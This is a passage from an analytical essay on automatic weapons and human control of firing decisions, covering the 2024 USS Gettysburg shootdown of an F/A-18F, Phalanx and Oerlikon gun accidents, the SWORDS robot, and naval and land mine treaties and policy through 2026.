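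4. At 23:23 the Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks. Two F/A-18Fs are returning from a refuelling mission, but the displays label them "unknown" and the team takes them for cruise missiles.
5. At about 23:24 the captain decides to engage in self-defence, the ship announces on the radio that it is firing, and the first SM-2 missile leaves.
6. Some 40 seconds later the ship fires a second SM-2 at the other jet.

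The first jet was at about 2,000 feet, flying at 300 knots, and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew saw the launch, assumed the missile was meant for a drone, and ejected when it turned towards them. The second crew switched on the afterburners and held off ejecting for one more second. The missile fired at them passed one or two plane lengths behind their jet after its motor burned out, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser had also marked a third friendly jet as a target but did not fire at it.

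No public account gives the Aegis setting in use. The sequence of events suggests that it required a person's consent, since the investigators treat the engagement as the captain's decision throughout. If Auto-Special had been on for this kind of track, the captain would have made no decision for them to criticise.

### Believing that the IFF worked

Marine Corps Times reports that investigators traced the error to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. People on the ship also thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the operators who had just come on watch did not know about the IFF malfunction.

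An example with invented numbers shows how much working IFF matters. Suppose that ten friendly aircraft and one enemy missile are in the sky, and the missile never gives a friendly reply. Working IFF misses the replies of only one friendly aircraft in a hundred, while faulty IFF misses those of half.

| | Friendly aircraft that appear silent, on average | Enemy missiles that appear silent | Chance that a silent track is friendly |
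|---|---|---|---|
| IFF works | 0.1 | 1 | 9% |
| IFF is faulty | 5 | 1 | 83% |

An object that doesn't answer is probably an enemy if the system is working but probably a friend if it is faulty, and the operator sees the same thing either way. A crew that doesn't know its system is faulty will confidently draw the wrong conclusion. The watch change was dangerous because the outgoing team knew that a missing reply meant little and the incoming team did not.

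Aegis also has an automatic safeguard that can override the crew's decision to fire. According to Eyer, the system sends an IFF query before any missile shot and blocks the launch if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. On the Gettysburg the safeguard had no effect because the replies did not get through. Eyer's sources told him that the ship's software had undisclosed faults that could hold up IFF replies, Link 16 position reports, and reports from the operators who identify aircraft by their radar emissions. He writes that one such operator recognised the jet correctly and pressed a button to report it, but did not say it aloud.

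A Navy officer confirmed part of this, telling reporters that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. The Aviationist nevertheless reports that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, which seems inconsistent with the malfunctions it lists. The investigators may have meant that the faults did not excuse the decision.

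### Why nobody stopped the second shot

The strike group worked by "command by negation", in which a subordinate commander acts on his own judgement unless a superior overrules him. A weapon in automatic mode works in a similar way, firing unless an operator stops it.

One of the strike group's legal officers noticed that a contact reported as a missile carried the markings of a friendly aircraft, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Calls for a ceasefire went out, but the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear them, TWZ reports.

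According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigators found that the admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet, and that watch teams across the group had the information and time to prevent the accident. The finding on time is debatable. About a minute passed between detection and the first launch, and 40 seconds between the two launches, so a superior who learned of the mistake from the first missile had 40 seconds to understand it and get an order through. The case is stronger for the hours before, when the group's staff could have found out that the cruiser's IFF kept failing.

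The investigators judged the captain most harshly. They called his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" and concluded that he had low awareness of the situation and his team could not help him regain it. They acknowledged that earlier events, some beyond his control, had constrained him. He had been surprised when the carrier's staff reassigned strike jets to air defence that evening, and he had called his superiors to object. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame, writing "I failed to effectively assess the total risk" when he signed off on the report.

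### What the Navy fixed and what it withheld

Within weeks the Navy had opened three inquiries, one into the shootdown, one into the strike group and one to collect safety lessons, as Breaking Defense's *Navy’s vice chief speaks out on friendly fire* (2025) reported. Most of the measures made public since then are repairs.

| Measure | Does it change who decides to fire? |
|---|---|
| More than $55 million to correct faults in Aegis, including the IFF problem | No |
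| 15 initiatives in combat training | No |
| A new Office of Warfighting Advantage, to build lessons from accidents into training | No |
| Distribution of the report to dozens of units | No |
| "Restrictive revisions" of air and missile defence procedures | Possibly |

The last row could describe a rollback. Shukla writes that the accident led to a sharp fall in flight operations and to tighter procedures, but he doesn't say what the procedures required, whether they moved the decision to fire to the carrier, or how long they lasted. He is the only source for them, and he misdates the report's release to April 2025. The second jet's crew and their colleagues apparently saw no quick reform. Investigators learned that accounts of the shootdown had appeared on social media because aircrew were upset that nobody was correcting the problem.

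Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* describes the Gettysburg report as the most heavily redacted of the four the Navy released that day. The public version leaves out many of the conclusions, the names of those responsible and any punishments. A senior officer told reporters, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world."

It is unclear even whether the Navy removed the captain, Justin Hodges, who handed over command about a month after the shootdown. Some reports say that the Navy relieved him, but "relieve" is also the ordinary naval word for taking over from someone, and The Washington Times describes the end of a standard two-year tour. The same redactions could easily hide a change to Aegis settings or firing rules. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that the Navy has announced no withdrawal of automated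 authority, and that the accident as described gave it little reason for one.

### The same causes as in 2003

Shukla compares the Gettysburg with the Tornado shootdown of 2003. The second Patriot case belongs in the comparison as well.

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | F/A-18F, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system displayed | An anti-radiation missile | A ballistic missile | An unknown aircraft or missile |
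| State of IFF | Aircraft's transponder probably dead, and codes missing at the battery | No fault reported | Ship's own equipment failing |
| Contact with others | Battery nearly cut off | Battalion in contact, but misled by matching reports | Data links unreliable, and the strike plan mostly missing |
| What released the missile | Crew's decision, probably by consent | Automatic mode, after an order to ready the launchers | Captain's decision |

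Failed identification, weak communication links, poor knowledge of the flight plan and training that did not match real combat recur across these cases, though not every case had all of them. These faults persisted two decades later, despite a much newer network. Texas Standard reported that the Gettysburg had the latest version of Aegis.

Patriot's computer labelled the Tornado as a missile and the crew accepted the label, whereas Aegis, with its sources of information failing, labelled the two jets "unknown" and the crew decided they were missiles. Automation bias still played a role. The crew trusted the absence of a friendly signal, and Breaking Defense reports that investigators faulted them for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

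### Would more human control have helped?

Requiring an operator's consent, as Weapon Safe did for Patriot, would have made no difference on the Gettysburg, because the captain made both engagement decisions himself.

Requiring the carrier's permission to fire might have worked better. Eyer writes that people on the carrier knew all along that the jet was friendly, and that one of them said so on the air defence circuit, but not forcefully enough to be heard. If the cruiser had needed permission, it would not have fired after a weak objection or no answer. The delay would have been less dangerous than for Patriot crews facing ballistic missiles, because a cruise missile at 500 knots takes three minutes to cover 25 nautical miles. That leaves time for a 20-second call to the carrier about one such missile, but calls about eight would be hard to fit in. The group could have required permission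 only during the hour when its own aircraft were landing. Shukla similarly argues that command by negation suits a force whose systems all work, and that the known faults called for tighter control.

More automation might also have saved the jet. A speed check could have flagged that a track at 300 knots was slow for an anti-ship cruise missile, although the Houthis' drones are slower still. An alarm for the state of the IFF would have been more useful. If the new watch had seen on a screen that the system had failed five times in five hours, the crew would have had a reason to doubt their own conclusion before the captain had to act on it.

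The two Aegis shootdowns also make it hard to write a general rule about how far a captain should trust the machine. Rogers would have done better to believe his displays in 1988, because the Vincennes's equipment was working. The Gettysburg's equipment was not working in 2024, so Hodges would have done better to doubt his displays, but the people who knew about the problem had just gone off watch.

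## Automatic guns at sea and on land

The Gettysburg's captain had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If real missiles had got past the ship's own missiles, the cruiser's last defence would have been the Phalanx, an automatic gun that the Stark also carried. The US Navy has used the Phalanx since 1980, and the navies of 15 other countries have it too.

Automatic guns have killed people on their own side, but first reports often leave it unclear whether the gun's control system started the firing, a person did, or a part broke. A commander can return the firing decision to a person only in the first case.

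### How the Phalanx works

A Phalanx is a single mount that holds a six-barrelled 20 mm gun, two radar antennas and a computer. It needs little from the ship except electricity and cooling water, so it may still work when the ship is damaged. An engagement runs as follows:

1. The search antenna measures the range, bearing, height, speed and heading of objects around the ship.
2. The computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between two limits. An operator can adjust the limits.
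3. The mount turns towards an object that passes these tests. At about 4.5 nautical miles a second, more precise antenna starts tracking it.
4. At about one nautical mile the gun either opens fire or recommends fire to the operator, depending on how the crew has set it.
5. The radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target, and the computer corrects the aim until they meet.

The gun has no IFF, so a friendly jet that flies towards the ship at a suitable speed passes the same tests as a missile.

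In manual mode the gun does not open fire, though its radar should still sound an alarm. The captain of the Stark said he had kept his gun in manual so that it would not shoot at friendly aircraft or ships, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. The gun also can't fire in every direction, because its mount turns only 150 degrees to either side.

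A missile flying at 550 knots takes 23 seconds to go from 4.5 nautical miles away from a ship to one, and another 6.5 seconds to hit it. At 1,500 knots, those times are about eight seconds and 2.5 seconds. If the gun recommends firing when the missile is one nautical mile away and the operator takes five seconds to approve, the gun has 1.5 seconds to destroy the slower missile, and the faster one has already hit. The operator could decide earlier, while the gun is still tracking, but only if he is watching and knows what the object is.

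### The El Paso and the Jarrett

In October 1989 the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone during an exercise off the US East Coast. As the wreck fell towards the sea, the gun fired on it again. Rounds struck the bridge of another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer. The gun appears to have fired the second burst automatically, since the drone still met its criteria for a threat and a person had no obvious reason to shoot at it.

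The frigate USS Jarrett had a similar accident in combat. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi battery fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles. The battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, reflective material that draws a missile's radar away from the ship. The Jarrett's Phalanx was in automatic target-acquisition mode, and it locked onto the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit the Missouri, two to three nautical miles away, but injured nobody.

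Accounts of the Jarrett incident mention no order to fire, so the gun probably fired automatically. The evidence is incomplete because "target acquisition" may describe only how the gun found its target, not whether a person authorized it to fire. It is also unclear why the gun accepted chaff as a target, since chaff soon slows to the speed of the wind. There is no public record of the Navy restricting automatic mode after either accident.

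### The Yugiri's early order

On 3 June 1996, Hawaiian time, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri accidentally hit an American A-6E attack aircraft with its Phalanx gun while firing at a target the aircraft was towing. This happened during the Rim of the Pacific exercise, about 1,600 miles west of Hawaii. Both aviators ejected, and the Yugiri rescued them.

Suspicion first fell on the American-made gun, which Japanese defence officials said was supposed to be programmed so that it could not shoot down the aircraft, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). A Japanese investigation concluded in October that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and it faulted the captain for missing the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese*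 (1996).

The error may have been a matter of seconds. The tow cable was at least two miles long, so at an assumed 300 knots the target passed any point a little over 20 seconds after the aircraft. An order given during that interval released the gun while the aircraft was still within range.

A person therefore authorised the shot, but the gun may have selected the aircraft automatically, either by locking onto it from the start or by acquiring the target and then following the cable up to the aircraft. The published findings don't establish which happened, or explain why the programming that was supposed to protect the aircraft failed to do so.

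American and Japanese officials stopped the ships from using live ammunition until the investigation was complete. This paused an exercise but did not change what a Phalanx could do in war. No later restriction by the Japanese navy is on public record.

### Why the Phalanx kept its automatic mode

The Phalanx is a ship's last defence, so if it waits too long, the missile hits the ship. Its engagements are also short, which makes requiring an operator's consent to fire much riskier than it would have been for the Gettysburg's crew, who could have called the carrier.

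Most of the accidents happened in exercises, where a navy can make the gun safer without changing its wartime settings. A gunnery officer can wait for the towing aircraft to report that it is clear, and the organisers can keep other ships out of the line of fire. Taking the gun out of automatic mode would not have prevented the 1994 accident on USS Lake Erie, in which a Phalanx fired two rounds during a maintenance test at the ship's berth in Pearl Harbor because nobody had done the checks that would have found them in the mechanism.

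Exercise rules would not have protected the Missouri. A blocked firing arc might have, and it could have been small, since a battleship 270 metres long fills only about four degrees of the horizon at two nautical miles. But the crew would have had to keep moving the arc as both ships manoeuvred, and a missile might have approached through it.

Use of the Phalanx has grown since. In 2004 the US Army asked for a quick defence against rockets and mortars fired at its bases in Iraq, and a trailer-mounted version of the gun arrived there the following year. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within a mile of the ship.

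### Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007 an Oerlikon 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at the army's Lohatla training centre. A story that a computer had gone out of control spread abroad from an article by ITWeb, a South African technology news site. It reported that the defence force was investigating whether a software glitch had caused the accident. Wired's military blog quoted that sentence in a post about robotic weapons that sometimes "start firing mysteriously on their own", and Boing Boing (2007) passed it on. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) also raised the software theory. But the ITWeb article also quoted a military spokesman who assumed that the problem was mechanical.

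Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades for South Africa's air defence artillery in the 1990s, supported the software theory. He told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times in trials, once knocking down the poles and rope meant to restrain it. He had also heard that Oerlikon had warned against fully automatic control of this model. His own observations show that the guns could move dangerously, but not that software moved the one at Lohatla.

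The defence minister, Lekota (2007), gave Parliament a very different account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. The eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and were firing at ground targets. Their crews had set them to manual mode, in which they aimed each gun and then clamped its barrels in place. In the other mode, "electric", the barrels move within boundaries stored in a computer. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung fully to the left, pointing along the line of the other seven crews, and fired a burst from one barrel.

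| | Early press story | Official account |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A "computerised" gun, swinging wildly | Manual, with the barrels clamped |
| Rounds fired | Hundreds, until the magazine was empty | 15 to 20 |
| Cause | Perhaps a software glitch | A mechanical failure in the traverse, which turns the gun |

The claim of hundreds of rounds comes from a newspaper story that the Mail & Guardian relayed. The official figures are also doubtful. In the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), the burst of 15 to 20 rounds that the minister described lasts an eighth of a second. That can't be right, because it implies at least 7,200 rounds a minute from one barrel, while a modern Phalanx fires 4,500 from six. The minister's written statement gives the duration as "under a second", and ITWeb later reported eight shells in two seconds.

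A board of inquiry under a retired general, Johan Jooste, reported its findings in January 2008. The connection between the traverse gearbox and the lever that selects hand or motor drive had broken, as Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota*. Judging by the lever's name, a clamped gun could swing if this connection failed, because the motor might still drive it with the lever at "hand", though the published summary does not state this explicitly. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The board also learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

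The police investigation also concluded that neither software nor negligence was to blame (Engelbrecht, 2008, *Software acquitted*). Young still suspected negligence, believing that the end-stops, physical barriers that keep a gun within a set arc, were missing. The finding about the pin doesn't resolve his concern, because a working end-stop should halt a runaway gun whatever sets it moving. The published findings don't address whether end-stops were in place or why the gun fired as it swung. Its crew may already have been firing when it moved.

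### What happened to the Oerlikon guns

The army stopped firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to a reply to Parliament published by People's Assembly. In December the soldiers' union called for every similar weapon to be taken out of service until independent experts had certified it, Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007) reported. By the time the board reported, the army had taken the guns out of use until the inquiry ended. The board recommended inspection and maintenance before any further training, a redesign, and new tests before the army accepted the guns again.

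These measures took a dangerous gun out of use, but they did not return any firing decision to a person, because according to the official account a person had controlled the gun all along. They were also temporary. The army was still operating its 35 mm guns in 2014, when the German company Rheinmetall won a contract to modernise them, according to Engineering News' *SA air defence artillery to be upgraded by German group*. Army Technology reports a separate order of spare parts for the same Mark 5 model.

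The public record does not show when live firing resumed or confirm that the army carried out the redesign. Lekota had promised to publish the results of the investigation, but some years later, after his successor confirmed that it was finished, an opposition party was still demanding the full report (Politicsweb, *Release Lohatlha Report*).

### SWORDS in Iraq

SWORDS, a small tracked robot carrying a machine gun, was made by the American company Foster-Miller and hurt nobody. A soldier operated it by remote control, so the robot had no authority to fire on its own. In early 2005 the Army was preparing to send 18 of them to Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. Only three arrived, in 2007.

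At a robotics conference in Pittsburgh in April 2008, someone asked Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground combat systems, what had become of SWORDS. "The gun started moving when it was not intended to move," he answered. Popular Mechanics reported that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost immediately. Within days The Register had published the story as *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008). Fahey had also spoken of a wait of 10 or 20 years before trying again, and Gizmodo's *Combat Robot Attempts Rebellion Against Human Masters in Iraq* presented this as an Army decision to suspend the program for that long.

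Foster-Miller and the Army's programme manager denied that the robots had left Iraq, according to a Wired post, *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded* (2008). A company spokesperson called the story "an urban legend". Engadget relayed the claim that the only uncommanded movements had happened before the robot's safety certification in 2006, and that each had led to further safety measures. Fahey told the conference that the gun had never fired on its own, but that "everybody lost confidence in it", according to National Defense.

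The correction was accurate about where the robots were, but the first story was close to the truth about how they were used. The three robots stayed in Iraq behind sandbags and never went on patrol. One person National Defense interviewed asked why the Army didn't just put the gun on a tripod if the robot could not move around.

Fear of an accident probably did much to end the programme. Shortly before the deployment, a robot had moved without a command during a demonstration for senior officers, and the three sent to Iraq were already distrusted when they arrived. But in August 2007, eight months before Fahey's remark, an Army spokesman quoted in *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) had blamed "limited funding" for holding up 80 more robots, which the Army never fielded. Popular Mechanics, in an update quoted by Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor*, complained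 that nobody had explained why the programme lost its money. Distrust may have contributed to the funding shortage, or the shortage may have ended a programme that could have overcome the distrust.

The Army also had not worked out tactics for armed robots, and it could not do so until it had enough of them to train with. It could manage without the robots because a soldier can carry the same machine gun, whereas a ship's crew has no substitute for the Phalanx when a missile is a mile away.

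## Mines: bans, remote control and the return of automatic detonation

Although a soldier had to give SWORDS every firing command, the Army did not trust the robot enough to send it on patrol. Armies have relied far more readily on mines, which need no soldier present. A mine explodes when a person, vehicle or ship touches it or comes close enough. The person who laid it chose the place and armed it, perhaps years earlier, but nobody decides to detonate it. An ordinary mine has no IFF and no operator who could abort, so it is the simplest kind of automatic weapon. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover it, however.

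Whether a weapon counts as a mine depends on its trigger, not its explosive. The Claymore is an American charge that throws fragments in one direction. According to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Pentagon doesn't count a Claymore as a land mine when a soldier fires it by command. With a tripwire attached, it is a mine, and American policy at the time allowed that only in Korea. Replacing the tripwire with a firing device operated by a soldier is one of the simplest ways to roll back automatic engagement.

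Governments can also keep mines automatic but limit how long they stay active. This reduces the danger to people who come along later, but a person still doesn't decide whether a mine detonates.

### The 1907 convention on naval mines

The Russian and Japanese navies laid mines on a large scale in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and many broke loose and drifted into shipping lanes. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, a Chinese delegate reported that mines had killed five to six hundred Chinese civilians on coastal vessels. According to *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines, 1907* (1907), on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, governments wanted to protect neutral trade and to keep enemy merchant ships safe from attack without warning. In the convention's preamble, published by the U.S. Department of State, they conceded that it was "impossible to forbid" such mines and that they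 could only restrict them.

The convention covered automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship strikes them. It had four main rules:

- A drifting mine had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it lost control of it.
- An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose.
- A navy could not mine an enemy's coast or ports for the sole purpose of stopping merchant ships.
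- A navy that laid anchored mines had to take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping. Once it stopped watching over them, it had to announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allowed.

The one-hour limit worked like a modern self-destruct timer. A navy could nearly always evade the rules on merchant ships and danger zones by citing a second purpose for a minefield or a military reason to keep it secret.

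Under a further clause, the convention applied only if every country in a war was a party, which made it almost useless in a large war. The American proclamation of the treaty, reproduced in U.S. Department of Defense's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), does not list Russia among the signatories. Bulgaria, which entered the First World War in 1915, signed, but the Dutch register Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* (1907) shows no ratification. The convention therefore never strictly applied in that war. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history, it has not strictly applied in any war since, although it has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that states treat as binding.

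During the First World War, navies laid mines on a scale the convention was meant to prevent. A German ship laid mines off the English coast the day after Britain entered the war, and one of them sank the cruiser HMS Amphion on 6 August 1914. That November, Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area and warned neutral ships of mines there. The warning was consistent with the rule on danger zones, but it also helped to close the sea to trade. In 1918 American and British ships laid about 70,000 mines between Scotland and Norway to stop German submarines.

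### American mines in the Gulf War of 1991

The delegates of 1907 worried about merchant ships. Land mines also endanger the army that lays them, which may have to cross the same ground.

American forces took 2.2 million land mines to the Gulf War and reported using about 118,000. Aircraft and artillery scattered them on the surface, with timers set to destroy them after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Nearly all were Gators, which are dropped from aircraft. GAO found no evidence that they had killed an Iraqi soldier, destroyed a vehicle or slowed a unit.

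The services counted 1,364 American casualties in the war, 385 killed and 979 injured. Land mines accounted for 81 casualties, including 12 deaths, and the services attributed none of the 81 to an American mine. The table also lists casualties from unexploded ordnance, munitions that had failed to detonate.

| Cause recorded by the services | Killed or injured | Could it have been an American mine? |
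|---|---|---|
| Iraqi land mine | 35 | No, if the record is right |
| Land mine of unidentified type | 46 | Possibly |
| Unexploded cluster munition | 80 | Possibly, because reports confused the two |
| Other unexploded ordnance | 16 | Possibly |

The last three rows add up to 142 people, and GAO concluded that nobody could tell whether American mines had hurt some of them. The reports used "mine" and "cluster bomb" almost interchangeably. In one document a soldier hit a tripwire that set off a mine, and in another the same soldier stepped on an Iraqi cluster bomb. GAO's other categories are also imprecise. It lists 18 deaths from friendly fire, about half the 35 that the Office of Technology Assessment had reported nine years earlier.

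The U.S. Department of Defense objected that there was no evidence that American mines had caused any of these casualties, and that unexploded ordnance might equally have caused some of those blamed on mines. Both points are fair, but they show only that the cause was unproven. The Pentagon's own reports make it hard to believe that the true number was zero. A document on the lessons of fratricide called casualties from friendly minefields a "major problem", and an Army report linked deaths to the failure to mark areas containing Gator mines and unexploded cluster munitions. Depleted uranium had let investigators trace friendly tank fire in that war, but the casualty records contained no comparably useful evidence for explosions underfoot.

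The timers also seem to have worked less well than the Pentagon claimed. At its stated failure rate of one in 10,000, about 12 of the mines should have survived. A contractor that cleared one of Kuwait's seven sectors reported finding 1,977. The Pentagon disputed this count, which included 746 anti-tank mines of one type, though American forces said they had fired only 432 of that type. Without that type, the count is still 1,231, or about 1 per cent of the other mines used, a hundred times the official rate. The Army's field manual put the failure rate at 2 to 5 per cent.

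American commanders had reason to worry about where their side's mines were. According to one Army report, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and advancing units entered minefields they did not know about. Unexploded cluster munitions, which act like mines on the ground, also slowed the advance. The 1st Cavalry Division chose a supply route that American munitions had saturated, and bomb disposal teams took about five days to clear two lanes through it.

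A joint report by the services concluded that commanders "were afraid to use" mines because of the risk of fratricide, and also blamed poor training. The Army had restricted training with live mines because it considered them dangerous. One officer told GAO that his unit had suffered ten casualties from a single type of mine while training in Germany in 1990.

No headquarters had ordered this restraint. A senior commander told GAO that commanders could use mines wherever they saw an advantage. Commanders also gave up little by not using mines, because the coalition was advancing against a weaker enemy and needed the ground clear. The after-action reports proposed remedies suited to a moving army, especially mines that soldiers could switch off to let their own side through and then switch back on.

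### The Ottawa Convention

The movement to ban mines aimed to protect civilians. In 1992 several groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, and on 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). It entered into force in 1999. Parties may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which the victim sets off. They must also destroy their stocks, clear mined land and help victims. The treaty still allows anti-vehicle mines, as well as weapons like the Claymore when a soldier fires them.

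Unlike the 1907 convention, the Ottawa Convention binds a country even if its enemy has not joined. It has greatly reduced stockpiles. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 157 of the 162 current parties report having no stockpile. The United States never joined, largely because it wanted to keep mines to defend South Korea.

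### Spider and its override

Because the treaty turned on who or what sets off the explosion, the United States could build a replacement that met its terms without joining. The Army began looking for one in 1997, and the result was Spider, a set of small grenade launchers that soldiers place by hand. It works as follows:

1. A soldier at a laptop activates a launcher unit, which throws out six tripwires.
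2. When someone touches a wire, the unit sends the soldier an encrypted signal. The laptop can be about 1.5 kilometres away, or 4 kilometres with a relay.
3. The soldier decides whether to fire. If he does nothing, nothing explodes.

The original design also had a setting that removed the soldier from the third step. Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider* describes this "battle override" mode, in which a touch on the wire fired the grenades automatically. In a passage quoted by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon justified the setting as a way "to respond to the combat environment" and added that the operator could take back control at any time. Human Rights Watch (2006) replied that the feature turned Spider into the kind of anti-personnel mine the treaty prohibits.

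The military argument for the override was probably the same as the one for Patriot's automatic mode. A Spider field can have 63 units with six launchers each, or 378 grenades, too many for one soldier to decide on individually if infantry cross the whole field at once. But operators would have been most tempted to use the override in confused fighting, when they were least sure who was touching the wires.

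By 2002 the programme was on hold while officials decided whether to include the switch. Congress then delayed the production decision planned for December 2005 and ordered the Army to review the possible indiscriminate effects of new mine technologies. In August 2006 Senators Arlen Specter and Patrick Leahy introduced a bill to ban the purchase of weapons set off by their victims, arguing that the technology to keep a person in control already existed (Congressional Record, 2006). The bill never became law, but pressure from Congress and the budget for fiscal year 2008 led the Army to drop the automatic mode. The Army then paid for a two-year study of how to compensate for losing it.

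DOT&E reported in 2010 that Spider could no longer engage targets on its own. In 2016 the Army's product manager told Shephard Media that a person had to press the button (*US Army tests Spider 1A (video)*). An operator still controlled every munition in the October 2018 tests that DOT&E described. By then the restriction had lasted about ten years, but not through a large war.

Like Weapon Safe on Patriot, Spider requires an operator's consent to fire, but the Army removed the automatic mode instead of adding a control that a crew might turn off. Restoring the mode would take new software and probably another argument with Congress. The Army dropped it before fielding Spider, so this was a rollback only by comparison with the mines that Spider replaced. C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018) accepts the Army's claim that Spider is not a land mine, as long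 as a person stays in control and soldiers collect the munitions afterwards.

### American policy from 1996 to 2026

The Spider munition system outlasted the policies that led to its development. Presidents have set American rules on mines by directive, so a later president can cancel them without a vote in Congress.

| Year | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Clinton | Gives up anti-personnel mines without self-destruct timers, except in Korea and for training |
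| 1998 | Clinton | Orders an end to all anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003, with alternatives for Korea by 2006 |
| 2004 | Bush | Drops those deadlines, keeps mines with timers and ends the use of all others after 2010 |
| 2014 | Obama | Gives up anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump | Lets commanders use anti-personnel mines with timers in any region |
| 2022 | Biden | Restores the limits of 2014 |
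| 2025 | Trump | Reverses limits again |

The Pentagon had already told GAO in May 2002 that it would miss the deadlines Clinton set. It had also read the 1998 order as banning only anti-personnel mines used alone, so it could keep them in mixtures with anti-tank mines.

The later changes followed the party in power more closely than any accident or battle. In 2020 the Trump administration lifted Obama's limits, arguing that they could put American troops at a severe disadvantage. Two years later the Biden administration restored them, citing the harm to civilians, especially children. In November 2024, however, Biden made an exception and approved anti-personnel mines to help Ukraine defend itself.

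Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports the 2025 reversal and what may be its first result. *Landmine Monitor*, the ban campaign's yearly survey, cites images suggesting that American forces may have used Gator anti-vehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. If they did, they probably scattered anti-personnel mines too, because the Air Force's standard Gator bomb holds 72 anti-tank mines and 22 anti-personnel mines. The evidence is inconclusive and concerns only the anti-vehicle mines.

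### Russia's neighbours leave the treaty

The first countries to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention all border Russia. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a government gives notice.

| Country | Joined | Withdrawal took effect | Plans for new mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to make or buy them |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 December 2025 | None reported by Human Rights Watch |
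| Latvia | 2005 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to make or buy them |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 January 2026 | One million, with production from 2028 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 February 2026 | Almost 15 million, starting in 2026 |

The Polish and Finnish figures come from The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). All five governments gave the growing threat from Russia as their reason, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). Russia is not a party to the treaty and has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine, so in a war with Russia these countries would have had to fight without a weapon that Russia was free to use.

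They also had a legal reason to act early. Under the treaty, a withdrawal does not take effect while the country is at war, so a government that expects an invasion has to leave before it begins.

Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty, citing Russia's use of mines. Human Rights Watch argues that the treaty allows no suspension and that Ukraine is still bound. Since then Ukraine has made and used new mines, including types that drones drop. The clause meant to keep countries bound by the ban in wartime has not stopped Ukraine from doing this, but because of the clause Ukraine is openly breaching the treaty rather than acting outside it.

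Campaigners point to casualties from mines and explosive remnants, which killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Civilians made up 84 per cent of those whose status was known. These figures are little help in judging the withdrawals, because all five took effect in the last days of 2025 or later. The two worst-affected countries, Myanmar and Syria, are also outside the treaty. In Myanmar fighters were laying new mines, and in Syria refugees were returning to contaminated land. If Poland lays its mines, the harm to civilians may come years after the decision.

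### Civilian harm, fratricide and the threat of invasion

The treaties were a response to civilian harm. Danger to an army's own troops made commanders hesitant to use mines and led to restrictions on training and requests for mines that could be switched off. Spider addressed both concerns, and the *Spider* entry in a U.S. Army weapons handbook describes it as a way to reduce risk to friendly troops and non-combatants. But the argument over the override was about who might touch the tripwire, and it was not prompted by a fratricide.

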